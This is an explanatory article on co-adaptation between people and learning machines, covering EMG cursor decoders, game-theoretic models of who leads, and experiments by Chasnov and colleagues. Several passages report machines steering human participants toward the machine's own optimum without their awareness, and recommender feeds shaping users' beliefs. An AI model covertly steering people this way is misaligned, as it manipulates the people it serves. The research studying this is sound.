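# Who adapts to whom when people and learning machines train each other

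## Two learners in one loop

Many machines now learn from their users while those users are still learning to operate them. Engineers who build devices that run on brain or muscle signals call this co-adaptation. It also occurs in recommender systems and in language models that companies train on human ratings. In all of these, the machine may come to serve the person's goals, or the person may come to serve whatever goal the designers set the machine to maximise, and the two outcomes can look alike to an observer.

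Gillam (2026), in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*, describes a cursor experiment at the University of Washington that has all the parts of such a loop in a simple form. A volunteer wears a strip of electrodes on one forearm and tries to keep a blue dot, the cursor, on a moving red one by tensing the forearm muscles. The electrodes record the muscles' electrical activity (electromyography, or EMG), and an algorithm called the decoder turns it into a command for the device, here a cursor velocity. The decoder has only 128 weights, one for each of 64 electrodes in each of two directions. The weights are random at the start of a five-minute trial, and the experimenters warn volunteers that they may have no control at first.

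The decoder then retrains on the volunteer's own signals. Malcolm, Uribe and Yamagami (2025), in *Federated Learning in Offline and Online EMG Decoding*, who reuse the task, explain the procedure. Roughly every 20 seconds the software takes the latest stretch of muscle activity and refits the weights. But refits them to what? Nobody can read off the velocity that the volunteer had in mind. The software uses instead the velocity that would have closed the gap between cursor and target, and looks for the weights $D$ that make this cost small:

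$$\|D u - v^{*}\|^2 + \lambda \|D\|^2$$

Here $u$ is the muscle signal, $v^{*}$ is the gap-closing velocity, and $\lambda$ is a number the designers choose to penalise large weights. The whole expression is the decoder's objective. An objective is what a learner tries to achieve, and designers write a machine's objective as a cost to minimise or a reward to maximise. The gap-closing velocity is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the designers' actual goal of a cursor that goes where the volunteer intends.

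The software does not jump straight to the refitted weights. It goes part of the way:

$$D_{\text{new}} = (1-\eta)\,D_{\text{old}} + \eta\,D_{\text{fit}}$$

The fraction $\eta$ is the learning rate: how far a learner moves at each update. The Washington team used a slow setting of 0.25 and a fast one of 0.75. (Papers on this interface tend to print the complementary number, the share of the old decoder that survives, so a "learning rate of 0.75" in them is the slow setting.)

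The volunteer is learning too. If lifting the wrist sends the dot left, for example, the volunteer may notice and do it more. The user's mapping from what they intend to the signals they produce is the encoder, or the "encoding model" in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Merel, Pianto and colleagues, 2015). Engineers don't write it and can't edit it. Mathematical models of the task usually give the volunteer an objective as well, which is to track the target closely without working the muscles too hard.

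This is a closed loop because each side's output becomes the other's input. The muscle signals go to the decoder, and the volunteer sees the cursor move. *Biosignal-based co-adaptive user-machine interfaces for motor control* (Madduri, Burden and Orsborn, 2023) contrasts this with open-loop training, in which engineers record signals while a person moves or imagines moving, without feedback, and then fit the decoder to the recording. If the engineers freeze the decoder in a closed loop, only the person learns. In co-adaptation, the person and the machine both learn while the loop connects them.

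### What can change in the person

Suppose that the volunteer's muscle signals look different at the end of the session. At least three kinds of change could lie behind that.

The volunteer may have changed only their behaviour. They still want the dot on the target and have found a better way to keep it there.

Or their preferences, meaning what they want, may have changed. A volunteer who began by wanting the closest possible tracking may, an hour later, mostly want to rest the arm, even if the cursor gets sloppier. Such shifts are easy to overcount, because people often choose differently only because their beliefs have changed. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff (2022), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, give the example of a woman who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities. If she stops believing it, she may well drop the preference, yet she wants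 sound teeth as much as ever. They separate such cases from changes in a person's basic evaluations, which are the only changes that count as preference shifts for these loops.

Some economists doubt that basic wants change at all. Stigler and Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences, together with changes in prices, income and information, can account even for addiction and fashion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives several arguments against this, including that self-restraint is hard to understand unless a person's motives can change, since people plan around appetites they expect to have later. That seems right, but with enough ingenuity one can still explain many changes in choice without supposing any change in wants. Someone who studies a loop only from its logs can therefore seldom tell whether people's wants have changed.

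A person's standard of judgement, the criteria they use to decide whether the system has done well, may also change. Someone who has lived with a jittery cursor for months may report that it is working fine on a day when they would once have sent it back for repair, even if what they want from it has not changed. Philosophers have a related idea, second-order preferences, such as a smoker's preference not to want cigarettes. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) uses the term "meta preference" for people's preferences about what their own preferences are or will be. Those are standards for a person's own wants, whereas a standard of judgement in a learning loop applies to what the machine produces. Both kinds of standard can affect how people judge changes in themselves. When someone's habits or tastes have shifted, the natural check is to ask them whether the shift was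 for the better, and their answer draws on such standards. If the loop has changed those standards too, the answer is no longer an independent check.

### What can change in the machine

The machine also has layers, and they are much easier to inspect than a person's. Its parameters, here the 128 weights, are the numbers that training adjusts at every update. They correspond loosely to a person's behaviour.

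The software's learning also depends on the data that define its reward or cost. In the cursor task, these include the recorded positions of the target and the cursor, which the software uses to calculate the velocities that would close the gap between them. With a different target path, the same formula would move the weights toward different values.

The designers wrote the objective, which is the formula itself, including $\lambda$. The Washington team ran the decoder with $\lambda$ at 100 and at 1,000. The experimenters made that change, and nothing a volunteer did with a forearm could have caused it.

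The comparison with the person breaks down at this point. Experience inside the loop can in principle reach a person's habits, wants and standards alike. In an ordinary learning machine it reaches the parameters and, where users supply the data, the reward. The written objective usually stays put until its designers rewrite it. (The exceptions are systems whose designers let software tune part of the objective, and even there somebody wrote the rule for the tuning.)

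### Why adapting is not the same as changing goals

A person can adapt to a machine without changing their goals. In a simplified version of the cursor task, there is one muscle and one dimension, and the target is at position 1. The volunteer produces a signal $E$, the decoder multiplies it by $D$, and the cursor lands at $D \times E$. With $D = 2$, a volunteer who wants to hit the target must produce a signal of 0.5. If an update cuts $D$ to 1, the same volunteer must double the signal to 1 to hit the same target. A person with a fixed aim has to adjust to the decoder's changes to keep achieving that aim.

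The volunteer's goal can also change while the muscle signal stays the same. Suppose that after the same update, a tired volunteer settles for getting the dot halfway to the target. That takes a signal of 0.5, the same as before, so an observer of the muscle would see no adaptation.

The encoder is also hard to measure, because researchers can't observe it directly and have to estimate it from pairs of situations and muscle signals. Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, points out that when the decoder changes, the volunteer also meets a different mix of cursor and target positions. The estimated encoder can therefore shift even when the volunteer's way of responding has stayed the same. Distinguishing such a shift from a real change in the volunteer's responses takes extra experimental structure, such as small random changes to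 the decoder.

### Three other loops

The same terms apply to systems that don't involve muscles. *Co-adaptive learning over a countable space* (2016) describes brain–computer interfaces and web search as versions of one problem, in which a learner must do a task through another algorithm whose rules it does not know. An old search engine with fixed rules was like a frozen decoder, since only the searchers adapted, by learning what to type. Once engines began to learn from searches too, the loop had two learners.

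A brain stimulator delivers electrical pulses to the nervous system, for example to reduce the tremor of Parkinson's disease. Radboud University's *Closed-loop optimization of experimental parameters for brain-in-the-loop systems* distinguishes between finding the best fixed settings for one person and adjusting the settings continuously to that person's neural state. The IT'IS Foundation's *Neuroengineering and Brain Interfaces* argues for continuous adjustment on the grounds that brain activity keeps fluctuating. The proxy for the symptom is often a brain rhythm that tends to accompany it. The person's side of the loop includes changes in the brain that the person does not choose and may not notice.

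A recommender feed picks which posts or videos to show and trains on what people do next, so it usually treats engagement, such as clicks and viewing time, as a proxy for what they want. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) separates these revealed preferences, which a system infers from actions, from stated preferences, which people give when asked. For example, Meta could ask people how much time they would want to spend on Facebook next month (*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, 2023). Users learn which taps bring more of what they like, and the feed may also influence the opinions, beliefs and tastes behind those taps, as *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) stresses.

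The remaining loop, a language model and the people who rate its answers, takes longer to explain. Such a model starts out as a network that developers train to predict text, which makes it fluent without making it especially helpful. To improve it, developers often use a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People read a prompt and two candidate answers and mark the one they think better. From a large number of these comparisons the developers train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score $r$. In the usual formulation, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

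$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, a rater should be equally likely to prefer either one, and if A leads by one point, the rater should prefer it about 73 percent of the time. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. The language model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. No person reads most of these answers, so the score serves as a proxy for a rater's choice, which is in turn a proxy for the quality of the answer.

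Up to this point influence runs one way, from the raters to the model. The loop closes when developers collect fresh ratings of the new model's answers, from people who have by then read a good deal of what the model writes. (Developers also train models on signals with no rater in them, such as whether a program passes its tests. Those parts of training are not a loop with a person, at least not directly.)

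In the cursor task, the experimenters place the red dot and neither learner can move it, but the target in the rating loop is the raters' standard of judgement, which can drift. If it does, the data that define the reward drift too, even though the developers have not changed the written objective.

### What to ask of each case

Three questions apply to all of these loops. What moved? Who set the goal? Can anyone undo the change?

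Anyone who says that both sides adapted needs to specify what changed in each. A person's habits, wants or standards might change, as might a machine's parameters, reward data or written objective. In the cursor task, the volunteer's behaviour and the decoder's weights probably changed, but claiming that anything else did would require separate evidence.

Even there, the volunteer and the experimenters both shaped the goal. The volunteer agreed to chase the red dot, and the experimenters drew its path and wrote the cost function. Madduri and colleagues note that engineers directly control and fully know only one of the two learners, the machine. They can write its objective but only influence the user's. Which side leads, meaning which one acts with the other's response in mind, depends on both sides' goals and how fast each learns, so writing the machine's objective does not by itself decide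 it. In a feed, the company picks the measure of engagement. With a stimulator, engineers and clinicians pick the signal and the target range. With a language model, whoever writes the raters' instructions sets part of the goal, and the raters set the rest through their choices.

A change to the machine is easy to undo if someone kept a copy of the old parameters, but people have no saved copy to restore. Madduri and colleagues compare skill with an interface to riding a bicycle, which stays with a person once learned, and a leftover skill at steering dots with a forearm does little harm. A shift in preference is harder to undo because the person may not want to go back. A shift in someone's standard of judgement is harder still, because somebody has to notice it first, and the person will be judging by the new standard. A record from before the change helps in that case, such as old outputs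 kept with the verdicts people gave them at the time.

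## Predicting who leads from goals and learning speeds

Given both sides' goals and how each one learns, game theory can predict where a loop will settle and which side will do better there. Researchers have tested some of these predictions on volunteers.

### A loop as a game

A loop can be treated as a game in which the person chooses an action $h$ and the machine an action $m$. Each side has a cost function that depends on both actions, $c_H(h,m)$ for the person and $c_M(h,m)$ for the machine. In the cursor task, $h$ would stand for the muscle signals and $m$ for the decoder's weights. Each side tries to make its own cost small but controls only one of the two actions. Unless the goals coincide, no pair of actions is best for both, and the outcome depends on what each side takes into account when it chooses its action.

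Suppose that each side treats the other's action as fixed and picks its best reply, the action that makes its own cost smallest. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions that are best replies to each other, so neither side gains by moving alone:

$$h^{N}=\arg\min_h c_H(h,m^{N}),\qquad m^{N}=\arg\min_m c_M(h^{N},m)$$

("Arg min" means the value at which the cost is smallest.) Pairs of people often end up at a Nash equilibrium. In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009) had two players compete for control in movement tasks modelled on the prisoner's dilemma and on a rope-pulling game, and most of the play settled at Nash solutions. When one person played both roles, one with each hand, they found cooperative solutions instead.

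In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one side leads. A person who leads chooses the action that is cheapest once the machine has replied to it:

$$h^{S}=\arg\min_h c_H\big(h,\,b_M(h)\big),\qquad b_M(h)=\arg\min_m c_M(h,m)$$

Here $b_M(h)$ is the machine's best reply to $h$. Swapping the human's and machine's letters gives the case where the machine leads. If the follower always has a single best reply, the leader does at least as well as at the Nash equilibrium, because it could have picked its Nash action.

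A leader can also commit to a rule instead of an action. Such a rule, called a policy, fixes the machine's action for every action that the person might take: $m=\pi(h)$. An employer who offers a commission does something similar, since the pay depends on what the salesperson sells. The person picks the best point that the policy allows, and the leader picks the policy with that choice in view. The result is a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium:

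$$\pi^{*}=\arg\min_\pi c_M\big(h_\pi,\pi(h_\pi)\big),\qquad h_\pi=\arg\min_h c_H\big(h,\pi(h)\big)$$

### A game with different answers

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, a preprint that became a *Scientific Reports* article in 2025, designed a game in which these equilibria fall at different points. They gave the machine the cost

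$$c_M(h,m)=\tfrac12 m^2-hm+h^2$$

and the person the cost

$$c_H(h,m)=\tfrac12 h^2+\tfrac{7}{30}m^2-\tfrac13 hm+\tfrac{2}{15}h-\tfrac{22}{75}m+\tfrac{12}{125}$$

The fractions look odd because the researchers first chose where the equilibria would be, then worked out the coefficients that produce them.

For a given $h$, the machine minimizes its cost by copying the person, so its best reply is $m=h$. Its optimum, the point it would reach if it controlled both actions, is $(0,0)$. The person's optimum is $h=0.1$ and $m=0.7$, where their cost is zero.

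If the machine's action is fixed, the person's best reply is $h=m/3-2/15$. Putting $m=h$ into that gives $h=-0.2$, so the Nash equilibrium is $(-0.2,-0.2)$.

When the person leads, the machine adjusts $m$ to match whatever $h$ they choose. The person's cost along the line $m=h$ is $\tfrac25h^2-\tfrac{4}{25}h+\tfrac{12}{125}$, which is lowest at $h=0.2$, so the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium is $(0.2,0.2)$.

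A machine that leads by committing to an action can count on the reply $h=m/3-2/15$. Its cost is then lowest at $m=-0.08$, to which the person replies with $h=-0.16$. (The experiments did not include this case, but it is useful for comparison.)

Now let the machine commit to a policy of the form $m=Lh$, a straight line through its own optimum with slope $L$. Along that line the person's cost is

$$c_H(h,Lh)=\Big(\tfrac12-\tfrac{L}{3}+\tfrac{7L^2}{30}\Big)h^2+\Big(\tfrac{2}{15}-\tfrac{22L}{75}\Big)h+\tfrac{12}{125}$$

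With $L=5/11$ the middle term vanishes, and the person's best choice is $h=0$. The machine's action is then also 0, which is its optimum. The person is still acting rationally, because $h=0$ is the best point on the only line available to them.

The consistent conjectural variations equilibrium also matters for the experiments. In this equilibrium, each side correctly conjectures how the other's action changes in response to its own, and acts optimally given that conjecture. In this game it lies at about $(0.276,0.373)$, with a machine slope of about 1.35.

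Putting each pair of actions into the two cost functions gives the following costs.

| Outcome | $h$ | $m$ | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Person leads | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Machine leads with an action | −0.16 | −0.08 | 0.108 | 0.016 |
| Consistent conjectures | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine leads with a policy | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

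Moving from Nash to the human-led point helps the person a good deal and leaves the machine no worse off. The machine's optimum is worse for the person than the human-led point (0.096 against 0.080) but still much better than Nash. Whether steering to the machine's optimum counts as harm therefore depends on what would have happened otherwise.

### Three ways for the machine to learn

Chasnov and colleagues recruited three separate groups of 20 people online and paired each group with a different learning rule. Participants moved a mouse or a finger sideways to set $h$ between −1 and 1. A bar on the screen showed the square root of their current cost, which makes small differences easier to see, and their instructions were to keep the bar as small as possible. They could not see the machine's action. Each session took 10 to 14 minutes.

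For the first group, the machine adjusted its action by gradient descent, meaning small steps in the direction that lowers its cost:

$$m_{\text{new}}=m-\alpha(m-h)=(1-\alpha)\,m+\alpha h$$

This update has the same form as the decoder's partial update in the cursor task, with $\alpha$ as the learning rate, but it ran 60 times a second. Each person completed two 40-second trials at each of seven learning rates, in random order. At rate 0 the machine held its action at −0.2, and at rate 1 it copied the person immediately.

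With the frozen machine, people's typical positions were close to the Nash equilibrium at −0.2. With the fastest machine, they were close to 0.2, the equilibrium where the person leads. In statistical tests, each group of positions differed clearly from the other equilibrium but not from the predicted one. So the fast machine became the follower, which benefited the person.

Participants did not need to plan this. When the machine copies at once, every mouse movement also changes $m$, and the bar shows the cost after the machine has responded. Someone who just looks for the shortest bar will end up near 0.2 without suspecting that the machine is following them. Chasnov and colleagues point out that the learning rate alone would not have produced the shift. If people had also used plain gradient descent, treating the machine's current action as fixed at each step, changing the rates would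 not have moved the resting point.

The second group faced a machine that tried to learn how people responded to it. Trials lasted 20 seconds and came in pairs. In one trial of a pair the machine played $m=Lh$, and in the other it added a small constant to its action. From the change in both actions it estimated the slope of the person's policy:

$$\tilde L_H=\frac{h'-h}{m'-m}$$

The machine then adopted the policy that would be best if the slope of the person's policy, $\tilde L_H$, stayed the same, $L_{\text{new}}=(1-2\tilde L_H)/(1-\tilde L_H)$, and repeated the process for ten rounds. It began by copying, with $L=1$. The person's best policy against a copying machine has a slope of −0.2, so the first update should raise $L$ to about 1.17. This increase changes the person's best policy, which leads to another update, and so on, with $L$ moving towards 1.35.

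People's policies and the machine's both ended close to these predictions. Their actions moved most of the way from the human-led point to the predicted one but stopped significantly short of it. The change again helped people, but this time it hurt the machine. In the table, the person's cost falls from 0.080 to 0.060 while the machine's more than doubles. A steeper line helps the person, who wants $m$ to be high without moving $h$ very far. The machine accurately estimated how people responded to its current policy but chose its next policy badly, because its rule ignored how they would respond to that one.

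For the third group, the machine tried out policies and kept what lowered its own cost. It again used pairs of 20-second trials over ten rounds, but now the two trials in a pair differed slightly in slope. The machine compared its median costs in the two trials, estimated which direction was cheaper, and moved the slope that way:

$$L_{\text{new}}=L-\gamma\,\frac{\tilde c_M(L+\Delta)-\tilde c_M(L)}{\Delta}$$

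Here $\tilde c_M$ is the median cost that the machine recorded, $\Delta$ is the small change in slope and $\gamma$ is the learning rate for the policy. The formula has no term for the person's cost, so the machine updated its policy without estimating what people wanted.

People moved from near 0.2 towards 0, the machine's optimum. Chasnov and colleagues report that the final actions and the machine's final cost did not differ significantly from the optimum, though the slopes did. A small gap in slope is expected because the rule should still be slightly above 5/11 after ten rounds. However, the preprint's test values and effect sizes for this group fit about ten data points, not 20. With 20, the remaining gap in people's actions would be right at the usual threshold for significance. That weakens the claim that people reached the optimum exactly, but the move towards it was large either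 way.

The machine also steered people to its optimum when it started from a slope of 0 instead of 1, when the researchers placed the optimum at other points on a small grid, and when they replaced the quadratic costs with curved ones of a kind economists use.

### Why speed is not the same as power

In this game, a person with a mouse did better than a machine that updated 60 times a second when speed was the machine's only advantage. A side that replies at once to everything is predictable, and the other side can benefit from that even if it searches blindly.

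But being slow does not give a player the lead either. The two machines that learned policies worked at the same pace. Both began by copying, applied their current policy instantly within a trial, and revised it after every pair of 20-second trials. Yet the machine that estimated people's slope lost ground, while the trial-and-error machine reached its optimum. They differed in the information they used for each revision. The first machine assumed that the slope would stay the same. The second compared its costs after people had responded to each policy, so those costs already included the effect of people's adjustment. People facing the copying machine were in the same position, since the bar they watched already included the machine's response.

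This suggests that whether a side's measure of success already includes the other side's response is a better test of who leads than which side is quicker. Relative speed matters because the other side must have time to settle between changes for its response to be included. The steering machine enforced its policy faster than anyone could probe it, but revised the policy slowly enough for people to adjust. A recommender that plans ahead for its users' reactions could lead in a similar way.

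The benefit of leading also depends on what the leader can commit to. In the table, a machine that commits to an action lowers its cost only from 0.020 to 0.016, while one that commits to a policy lowers it to zero. If the two sides had the same goals, neither could gain at the other's expense by leading.

A follow-up experiment by Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024), *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, changed the information participants saw. It used the same gradient descent rule, with five rates and 25-second trials. Some participants saw a circle whose size showed their current cost. Others saw a seven-by-seven grid of dots around the cursor, shaded to show what their cost would be at nearby positions if the machine's action did not change. Each version of the game had 30 participants.

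With the circle, the earlier result held in games where the person, the machine or both controlled two numbers instead of one. People stayed near the Nash equilibrium against slow machines and could lead against fast ones. The team tried the heat map only in the game with two numbers on each side. The trend was the same, but people's choices were closer to Nash overall, so the extra information made them worse leaders, at least in this game. This makes sense because the map didn't show how the machine would respond. Someone who follows the lighter dots is playing as if the machine's choice will stay fixed, but against a fast machine the colours change as soon as they move.

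Part of this difference may have come from the machine's speed rather than the display. The circle version ran at 60 samples a second and the heat map at 24. If the machine updated once per sample, as in the published algorithm, the same nominal rate made it adapt more slowly in the heat-map version, and a slower machine pushes people towards Nash regardless of the display. Repeating the comparison with the machine adapting at the same speed in real time would show how much of the shift was due to the display.

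### Choosing to follow

In these experiments the researchers set the machine's pace. The operator of a real system can often set it too, and so choose who leads. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) analyse this choice for institutions that score people who want a better score, with a spam filter as the running example.

Suppose a filter stays in place for months. Spammers can study it and write emails that get past it, so the filter leads and they follow. Now suppose the filter retrains every few hours while the spammers change tactics once a week. Beating today's filter is of little use, so the spammers lead by choosing emails that will get through after the filter has retrained on those emails. Zrnic and colleagues cite a real case in which ride-hailing drivers logged off together to trigger surge pricing and came back once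 fares had risen.

They prove a general version of this. If one side updates much more often than the other, the faster side nearly reaches its best reply before the slower side moves again, and play approaches the equilibrium in which the slower side leads. The proof assumes that people eventually do about as well, on average, as they would have with the best fixed choice. It also requires a wide gap between the two speeds, so it applies less well to loops in which both sides learn at a similar pace.

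Why would an institution ever want to follow? Take one that predicts an outcome from people's features by linear regression, where everyone can shift their features by a distance of up to $B$ to raise their prediction. Let the true weights have length 1. If people shift by $b$ in the direction that pays best and the institution then refits, the weights shrink by a factor of $1/(1+b^2)$, and people gain

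$$\frac{b}{1+b^2}$$

This is largest at $b=1$. People who lead will stop there even if they could go further, because a bigger shift would make the institution discount their features more heavily. If the institution leads, its weights are already fixed when people respond, so people shift all the way to $B$. The institution has to anticipate this by shrinking the weights further.

With $B=2$, people gain 0.5 when they lead and 0.4 when they follow. The institution's loss, beyond unavoidable noise, is 0.25 when people lead and 0.4 when it leads. So both sides prefer that people lead, and people also distort their features only half as much when they do. When $B$ is 1 or less, it makes no difference who leads.

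The linear example assumes that the institution can't add a constant to its predictions. Such a constant would cancel a shift that everyone makes equally. But Zrnic and colleagues also prove that neither side does worse when people lead in a logistic regression model where only people with a negative label shift their features, and their simulations show that both sides can do better. The work involved no human subjects, and its results do not carry over to every game. In the game of Chasnov and colleagues, for example, the machine does slightly better by leading with an action (0.016, where lower is better) than by following the person (0.020).

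If both sides want to lead and both can choose their pace, each has a reason to wait for the other. Zrnic and colleagues remark that this could prevent any interaction.

### From a mouse to a working system

In the human experiments, the person and the machine each controlled only one or two numbers. Searching for the shortest bar is easy along a single line but much harder with many muscles or many possible posts to click. Isa and colleagues found the same shift from Nash to human-led play in a simulation with 64 numbers for the person and 128 for the machine, but the simulated person followed a search rule that the researchers wrote. The simulation shows that the mathematics scales up, but leaves open whether real people would behave the same way with that many numbers.

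The researchers also assigned the person's cost function and displayed the cost continuously, so they could calculate the equilibria before the experiment began. In most working systems, nobody knows the person's cost function, and it has to be inferred from behaviour. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* describes a robot that assists wrist movements and estimates its user's cost function during the task. In one experiment with 20 participants, the estimates for a representative participant settled in about 20 seconds. Such estimates could be used to calculate equilibria when the person's cost function is unknown, though they depend on the form of cost function that the designers assume. An overseer needs the person's cost function to predict where steering will end, but the trial-and-error machine could steer without it.

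Hiding the machine's action probably helped the machine too. A participant who knew their behaviour in one trial would shape the policy in the next might have accepted a longer bar for a while to teach the machine a better slope. Chasnov and colleagues acknowledge that people who reason at the machine's level could reduce its advantage, and that the machine could then go a level higher. They did not see this happen, but participants had only ten rounds to work out a rule nobody had explained. In *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning Under Bounded Rationality*, Chasnov (2024) warns that highly capable systems may find ways to influence people without their realising it. The experiments make that plausible for a simple task, but they do not compare informed with uninformed participants.

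Sessions of under 15 minutes also can't reveal much about what would happen over months of mutual adaptation. People had little time to form habits, and they had no reason to revise their idea of a good result, since the bar showed them how well they were doing. Their objective came from the instructions, and the machine had no way to alter it. When the slope changed, the position that gave the shortest bar changed too, and people moved there. The machine steered their actions, but the experiment had no measure that could have detected a shift in their preferences.

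## Measuring which side has changed

A falling tracking error shows that a person and a machine are doing better together, but not which of them has learned. The volunteer may have gained skill, the decoder may fit better, or both. In some systems, other parts can improve too. In devices that turn brain activity into speech, for example, a language model often cleans up the decoder's noisy guesses at words. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of these devices, warns that the output can be more fluent than the brain signals justify. A user's scores could rise because engineers installed a better language model, even if the user learned nothing.

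### Swapping the partners

One way to estimate how much each side contributed to the improvement is to test every version of the person with every version of the machine. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a volunteer's average tracking error falls from 20 at the start of training to 8 at the end. Suppose also that researchers could somehow test the volunteer from the start of training with the machine from the end, and the volunteer from the end with the machine from the start.

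| | Untrained user | Trained user |
|---|---|---|
| Old decoder | 20 | 16 |
| New decoder | 14 | 8 |

The new decoder alone takes 6 points off the untrained user's error. Training alone takes off 4 points with the old decoder. But the total improvement is 12, so 2 points remain, and they come from the pairing: the trained user and the new decoder suit each other better than their separate gains would suggest. If $e(U,D)$ is the error of user $U$ with decoder $D$, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after, then

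$$\text{pairing}=e(U_0,D_1)+e(U_1,D_0)-e(U_0,D_0)-e(U_1,D_1)=14+16-20-8=2$$

Those 2 points belong to neither side alone. Removing only the new decoder from the final pair loses 8 points and removing only the training loses 6, so adding the two losses counts the 2 points twice. Splitting them evenly would be a convention rather than a measurement.

The pairing can also matter far more than this. In the one-muscle task, the decoder's multiplier halved from 2 to 1 and the volunteer's signal doubled from 0.5 to 1. The old signal with the new decoder would have produced 0.5, and the new signal with the old decoder would have produced 2, when the target was 1. But the joint error was zero both before and after, so a record of performance would not have revealed that either side had changed.

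### The cell that needs a second group

Researchers can test the trained user with the old decoder by loading its saved weights and keeping the test short, so that the user has little time to readapt. They can't test the untrained user with the new decoder, because by the time that decoder exists, the user has already trained and can't be returned to their earlier state.

People who have apparently unlearned a skill still keep some of it. In *The retrieval of previously learned motor memories*, Rezaei, Areshenkoff and colleagues (2026) had 32 people steer a cursor by pressing on a force sensor. For 320 trials the cursor moved 45 degrees clockwise of the direction in which they pushed, and they learned to compensate. The researchers then removed the rotation for 120 trials so that the habit would fade. When the rotation returned a day later, people's errors over the first 16 trials were clearly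 smaller than on the first day, and they adapted faster.

Filling the missing cell therefore requires people who have never used the interface to try the first volunteer's finished decoder. But that decoder is fitted to the volunteer's own forearm. Malcolm and colleagues could tell whose decoder it was from the weights alone. A stranger may do badly with it because their arm is different, as well as because they lack practice, so the comparison has to allow for differences between people.

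An easier substitute is to run the new decoder on old recordings of the untrained user. *The Cybathlon BCI race* describes a version of this. Two people with tetraplegia were training for a contest in which competitors steer a racing game through a brain–computer interface. After every session, the team trained a candidate decoder on the new data and simulated its performance. It discarded most candidates because they were no better than the decoder in use.

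Replay misses how the person would have responded to the new decoder. If the decoder had sent the cursor too far left, the user would have pushed right, but the recording doesn't contain that correction. Malcolm and colleagues compared simulated and live versions of the cursor task while studying ways to train decoders without pooling people's raw data. In the simulations, these methods seemed able to improve both performance and privacy, but live users had performance problems that the simulations had not predicted.

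Researchers can reset a simulated user, which lets them make a comparison that nobody can make with one person. *Neural Control and Learning of Simulated Hand Movements* (2026) describes a virtual user that learns to control a muscle-signal interface. It needed about 162 million steps to reach 95 percent of its best performance when it carried over what it had learned in an earlier phase, and about 260 million when the researchers wiped its memory and started again. The result depends on how closely the simulated user's learning resembles a real person's.

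### What the Washington team measured

The University of Washington's cursor study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, is among the most careful attempts to measure change on both sides. *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Madduri, 2024), the lead author's doctoral thesis, gives the details. Fourteen volunteers each completed 16 five-minute trials in two blocks of eight. Each block covered, in shuffled order, every combination of a slow or fast decoder learning rate, a low or high penalty on large decoder weights, and two random starting decoders. The target followed a different path in every trial.

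The clearest evidence that people learned is that their errors in the middle and at the end of a trial were lower in the second block than in the first. The software reset the decoder at the start of each trial, so the decoders in both blocks started from the same weights and followed the same rules. Something that lasted from one trial to the next must have caused the improvement, probably the volunteer's skill. Part of the gain may still have come through the decoder, because a more skilled volunteer gives it better data to learn from.

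To find out what the volunteers had changed, Madduri estimated their encoders. For each 20-second stretch between decoder updates, she used linear regression to find the matrix $E$ that best predicted the muscle signals $u$ from what was happening on the screen:

$$u=E\begin{bmatrix}\tau\\ \dot\tau\\ \tau-y\\ \dot\tau-\dot y\end{bmatrix}+\beta$$

Here $\tau$ is the target's position, $y$ is the cursor's position, a dot marks a velocity, and $\beta$ is the resting level of muscle activity. Each position and velocity has a horizontal and a vertical part, so $E$ has eight columns, and it has one row for each of the 64 electrodes. The target columns describe how the volunteer anticipates the target's movement, and the error columns describe how the volunteer corrects mistakes.

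As a check, Madduri rebuilt the muscle signals from $E$, passed them through the decoder and compared the resulting cursor movement with the real movement. $R^2$ measures the fit, with 1 being perfect and 0 no better than always guessing the mean. It averaged 0.72 for position and 0.75 for velocity, while signals shuffled in time scored below zero on both. The estimates were less accurate over 60 seconds than over 20, and Madduri acknowledges that the model does not generalise well.

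Fast decoders made performance worse. Error fell less over a trial than with slow decoders, and the estimated encoders also changed less. Madduri suggests that the fast decoders may have changed too quickly for volunteers to match, and that slow updates are less sensitive to random fluctuations in muscle activity.

Faster machines helped people in the mouse game, but there the two sides had different goals, so leading was an advantage, and the machine followed one steady rule. In the cursor task, both sides want a small error, and a fast decoder jumps most of the way to a new fit about every 18 seconds, based on one short, noisy stretch of data. People can learn to use a steady rule, even a fast one, more easily than a mapping that keeps shifting.

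### How a penalty on the machine can shift work to the person

Raising the penalty on the decoder's weights had no detectable effect on how much the tracking error improved. But the decoder's weights became smaller, and the volunteers' estimated encoders became larger. Madduri calls the size of each matrix "effort", so by this measure the volunteers worked harder when the penalty was higher.

Her game-theoretic model predicts this. It gives each side a cost made up of the shared tracking error and a penalty on its own effort. In the one-muscle task, with the target at 1, the costs are

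$$c_E=(DE-1)^2+\lambda_E E^2,\qquad c_D=(DE-1)^2+\lambda_D D^2$$

At a Nash equilibrium where neither side has given up and stopped at zero,

$$\frac{E}{D}=\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_D}{\lambda_E}},\qquad DE=1-\sqrt{\lambda_E\lambda_D}$$

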